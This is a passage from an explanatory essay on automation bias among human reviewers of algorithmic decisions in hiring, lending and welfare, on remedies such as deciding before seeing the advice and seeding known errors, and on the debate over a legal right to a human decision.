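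None of these replies provides the evidence Green demands. The AI Act requires qualified overseers and suitable tools, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, which ran the JRC study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The Parliament Magazine article therefore calls for mandatory tests of oversight. Such tests would keep the reviewer while adopting the most useful part of Green's proposal. If reviewers in a realistic trial left 11 errors where the machine alone had left 10, the deployer would have to change the procedure before using it on real applicants.

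### Which remedies researchers have tested

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

The remedy with the most direct support is to have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received AI support either before or after their first judgment. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making that judgment.

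In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals. In one design, they decided first and could then revise their choice. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites this as one of several experiments on what psychologists call cognitive forcing.

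The main drawback of independent judgment is the time it takes. If an employer receives 3,000 applications and a recruiter needs 15 minutes to judge each one, the employer has to pay for 750 hours of work and loses most of the savings from the software. Hiding the software's advice in a random tenth of cases would take 75 hours, but would protect only the applicants in that sample.

#### Training and warnings

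The evidence for training is mixed. Half of the people in the Washington study took an implicit association test, a sorting task used in some workplace training on unconscious bias, before they screened the CVs. They tended to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job about 13 per cent more often. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between individual groups was significant, so the result merits further research but does not prove that training works.

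Warnings seem even less effective, since the professionals in the JRC's study followed the generic model as often as the fair one despite the researchers' warning. This raises doubts about the AI Act's reliance on awareness to counter automation bias. Explanations may not be enough either. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it repeatedly.

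Letting people experience a machine's failures seems more effective than telling them about the risk. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained operators of a simulated process plant to work with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The experiment had only 24 participants and used a technical task, so it does not show that recruiters or loan officers would respond the same way.

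#### Seeded errors

An employer can continue this practice after training by adding invented cases with known mistakes to a reviewer's ordinary work. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The added cases should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching simulated baggage images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Errors are also rare in the work of someone reviewing good software, and the added cases make them more frequent.

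Seeded errors also let the employer measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes, which it can't do with ordinary cases because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. A small employer would therefore need many months to judge one person. The seeded errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because a reviewer who reliably spots an impossible date of birth may still overlook a biased ranking. Neither the JRC nor the Washington study tested seeded errors, so the case for using them in hiring or lending rests on evidence from other work.

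#### Monitoring overrides

In the full JRC report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions, let staff justify their overrides, and give them data on their own performance and biases. These proposals, which the experiment did not test, came from the findings and from workshops with experts and policymakers.

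An override rate is easy to collect but does not show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 100 decisions, and two reviewers each overturn seven of those decisions. The first corrects three errors and creates four, which leaves 11, while the second corrects six and creates one, which leaves five. A manager who sets a target of 7 per cent would treat them as equally good, and might push a third reviewer to overturn sound decisions to reach it. A rate close to zero over thousands of cases is a useful warning that nobody may be checking, but the employer has to have someone re-examine a sample to find out.

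The sample should include decisions the reviewer accepted as well as those they changed, since most missed errors are among the accepted ones. Comparing results for men and women, or for different nationalities, can reveal the patterns that could not be seen in single cases in either of the large experiments. Lenders can check outcomes only for the people they accepted, because they never learn whether those they refused would have repaid. Defaults may also take years to appear, but Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer.

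## Should people have a right to a human decision?

Experiments give little reason to expect that a human reviewer will reliably catch a machine's mistakes. But people who are refused a job or a flat may have other reasons to want a person to decide, such as being heard. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and AI ethics guidelines, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. Such endorsements can have little practical effect. Canada's directive, for example, doesn't give anyone a right to have a person decide again.

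The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq doubts that the right is justified. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines decisions that public bodies make in large numbers, such as welfare and bail decisions. People design every machine that makes these decisions, so the right must mean more than human involvement at some point. Huq takes it to mean that a person judges the individual case after the software has assessed it. That person could decide every case before the result takes effect, or only hear appeals. Instead of adding this human review, public bodies could build a better machine.

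### Correcting errors

Huq discusses a case that seems to support the right. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq replies that the error rate of the whole system matters more than one case. If reviewers correct the mistake in Taylor's case but make more mistakes in other files, applicants as a group are worse off. Huq's main example is federal sentencing in the United States, where judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005, the differences between their sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This evidence is suggestive but imperfect, because two judges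 may have good reasons for giving different sentences.

Huq also objects to a narrower right to appeal only against refusals. Some of those who appeal will have been rightly refused, and a reviewer who believes them may give away money that someone else needs. Where the law lists the facts that count, applicants may have nothing relevant to add. If the software lacks important data, the agency should fix that for everyone.

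These objections work well against routine second opinions but less well in the case of Robodebt, where payslips could expose the faulty method and the tribunal's rulings alerted the department to it early. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such problems, but prefers audits.

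Correcting errors therefore mostly requires better machines and a quick way to fix wrong data. People still need to be able to appeal to a human when they dispute the software's method. Error correction becomes a weaker reason for involving people as machines improve.

### Being heard

People may want to put their case even if it does not change the result. Huq describes research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links the chance to be heard by an official with greater later compliance with the law, though other researchers have challenged the evidence. Huq does not think this interest can support a right, and suggests that insisting on a human reviewer might be "little more than an aesthetic preference". Legislatures change people's benefits without hearing each of them, and a defendant may find a criminal trial as baffling as an algorithm.

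The law professors Kaminski and Urban take this interest more seriously in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that people are entitled to notice and a fair hearing when an authority takes something important from them. The right would also cover decisions by companies. It would supplement system-wide regulation, so it is compatible with Huq's call for better machines.

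One existing scheme for handling challenges is the US law on credit card bills. A cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold that amount while the card company investigates. The scheme shows that companies can handle many challenges and that the law can protect people while they wait. It is harder to copy for rejected job applicants, who dispute an assessment rather than a charge and cannot have the job while they wait.

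To be heard, people need to be able to appeal to a human, but a human does not have to make every initial decision. Software can record an objection, but that gives the applicant no assurance that anyone with the power to change the result has considered it. Greater accuracy does not remove the interest in being heard, because people who are rightly refused may also want a hearing.

### Facts no rule foresaw

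*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes individualised justice as the idea that people deserve to be assessed case by case, as unique individuals. A predictive model cannot fully provide this, because it generalises between people who have the same recorded features.

Suppose two people with equal incomes apply for a flat, and each has missed three rent payments. One gambled the money away, and the other lost work while caring for a dying parent. A model without data on the reasons would give them the same score. Its designers could add a question about caring for relatives, but the next applicant may have missed payments because a bank froze the wrong account. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

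This is the best argument for having a person make the decision, and it stands even if machines are more accurate on average. Huq replies that people generalise too, and that designers can give software evidence about the individual. Advances in AI have strengthened this reply. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have generative AI analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommend a ruling. Such software could take the dying parent into account even if nobody had created a field for it.

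Someone must still decide how much an unforeseen fact should count. Huq is closer to Binns on this point than the title of the article suggests, because Huq considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. In Nevada, a human referee would sign or revise each ruling, but the plan was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which leaves little room for individual justice.

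Binns also points out that people may receive human judgment unevenly. If an official listens carefully to one tenant but hurries through another's file, the second tenant has a fair complaint.

#### Accusations about the past

Huq concedes a point that matters for the Uber and Michigan cases. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed if it had been another colour.

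Suppose that nine in ten drivers with a certain pattern of detours are cheating, and a platform closes the account of every driver with that pattern. The platform will be right nine times in ten, but an honest driver with the pattern would also lose the account, so the penalty gives that driver no reason to stay honest. Huq accepts that penalties based on this kind of statistical evidence do not deter wrongdoing, but gives the point little weight because governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

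Uber's fraud flags and Michigan's fraud findings, however, were accusations about what people had already done. Such accusations need evidence about the individual, including that person's own account. Software can collect some of this evidence, so the need for it is an argument for a proper investigation more than for a human investigator. Sabera's *Beyond "Fairness"* goes further, arguing that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe the right to be treated as an individual, even if they become fairer and more accurate.

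### Dignity and perceived fairness

Huq does not assume that people show more respect than machines do. A person seeking welfare may have to discuss personal failings with a hurried stranger, who may also dislike the applicant. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. An automated application could likewise spare welfare applicants some embarrassment.

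Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This seems convincing for child custody but much less so for a parking fine.

Dignity also depends on how an organisation treats other people. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human service that elites receive while others get software, such as having a person review the posts of a select few social media users. If a bank gives wealthy customers an adviser and has a program decide for everyone else, the people it refuses may feel that the bank ranks them lower, however accurate the program is. Letting everyone appeal to a human would reduce this inequality without forcing people who prefer a machine to deal with an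 official.

Studies of perceived fairness suggest that people's preferences depend on the decision. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) asked participants to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants found the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but found the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating people. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated AI as highly as human experts, or higher, for high-impact decisions. Both studies used imagined cases, and people who have lost a job or a benefit may react differently.

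Following these preferences can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city returned to human judgment because of community pressure, and then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade in time. A right based only on those preferences would then lose its support, but Binns's argument would be unaffected.

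### Someone to hold responsible

A human signature does not always show who is responsible. Robodebt involved many officials and ministers, yet it took a royal commission to establish what they had done. To make someone responsible, the law has to hold the organisation liable and give a named official the power to correct or stop the system, which it can do without requiring a person to decide every case.

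Huq argues that a mistaken decision is not necessarily a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so they accept that some convictions will be mistaken. The important question is therefore whether the system was flawed. But criminal courts also let convicted people appeal. A machine that makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions will make 1,000 in a million. Greater accuracy reduces the number of people affected, but the organisation still owes each of them access to someone who can correct the mistake.

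### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. The software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. Huq leaves most of the details to later work, including what privacy and equality would require.

Calibration has a narrower meaning in machine learning. Binns explains it as how closely a model's estimates match what happens. If a lender's model gives 100 people a 90 per cent chance of repaying, about 90 of them should repay. Even a perfectly calibrated model can treat groups very differently. In this invented example, the model gives every applicant a score of either 90 or 50 per cent, and the lender refuses those with 50.

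| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 90%, accepted | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants scoring 50%, refused | 200 | 500 |
| All applicants who would repay | 820 | 700 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| Share of good payers refused | 12% | 36% |

The scores are correct for both groups, but good payers in group B are about three times as likely to be refused. Huq acknowledges that the common measures of error cannot all be equal across groups at once, and that more accurate predictions alone do not settle which measure should take priority. A court enforcing the right would have to choose which measure to prioritize.

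An individual would also struggle to use this right, because a refused applicant sees only one score, not the table. A regulator or an organised group would have a better chance of getting the data. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for groups to have a recognised right to contest AI systems, which could serve Huq's aim of improving the whole system.

Huq's proposal is most convincing when an agency can later compare its predictions with results and wants to know about its errors. It is least convincing when the agency benefits from its errors, as the Australian department did when it collected money on false debts. People outside the agency then need a way to force it to address its mistakes.

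### Who uses the right, and what it costs

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of how well people know their rights. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), 37 per cent of the 1,480 respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Digital skills did not seem to help, as the figure was 40 per cent among the most skilled. People also seem to have been partly guessing, since 37 per cent believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up.

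People also fail to recognise automated decisions. The survey described someone who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing, and only 36 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm was a probable cause. The scenario was based on the real case of a man named Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him. A right to a human decision would not have helped him until he knew that software had excluded him.

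Nineteen per cent of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain, though software was not necessarily involved. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the regulator and 39 per cent did not complain at all. Of that 39 per cent, 31 per cent did not know they could complain, 27 per cent did not know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point in complaining.

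KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States denied 3.4 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2022. Patients and doctors appealed against about 10 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 83 per cent of those they reconsidered. The figures cover decisions by staff as well as software. People with good cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed against were probably wrong less often. Still, the figures are evidence against the fear that appeals mostly come from people with bad claims.

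Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals. Suppose software wrongly refuses 200 people, half of whom have a lawyer or a confident friend to help them. If 40 people with help and 10 without it appeal, and half of each group's appeals succeed, 80 people with help and 95 without it remain wrongly refused. The appeals correct 25 mistakes but create a gap between the groups. Abolishing appeals would close the gap, but it would also leave all 200 people without a remedy.

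Requiring a person to make every decision would remove this advantage for people who know how to complain, but it would cost more and delay even applicants whom software could approve in minutes. It would also expose everyone to any prejudices officials have. Limiting the requirement to refusals would spare successful applicants the delay, but refused applicants would still depend on how carefully an official read their file.

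Appeals can also become slow. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* that the Dutch regulator received more than 13,500 privacy complaints and tips of all kinds in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. According to PPC Land, European regulators have warned that AI is partly responsible for the growing number of complaints. AI can help someone without a lawyer write a good objection, but if regulators and companies do not hire more reviewers, everyone will wait longer for an answer.
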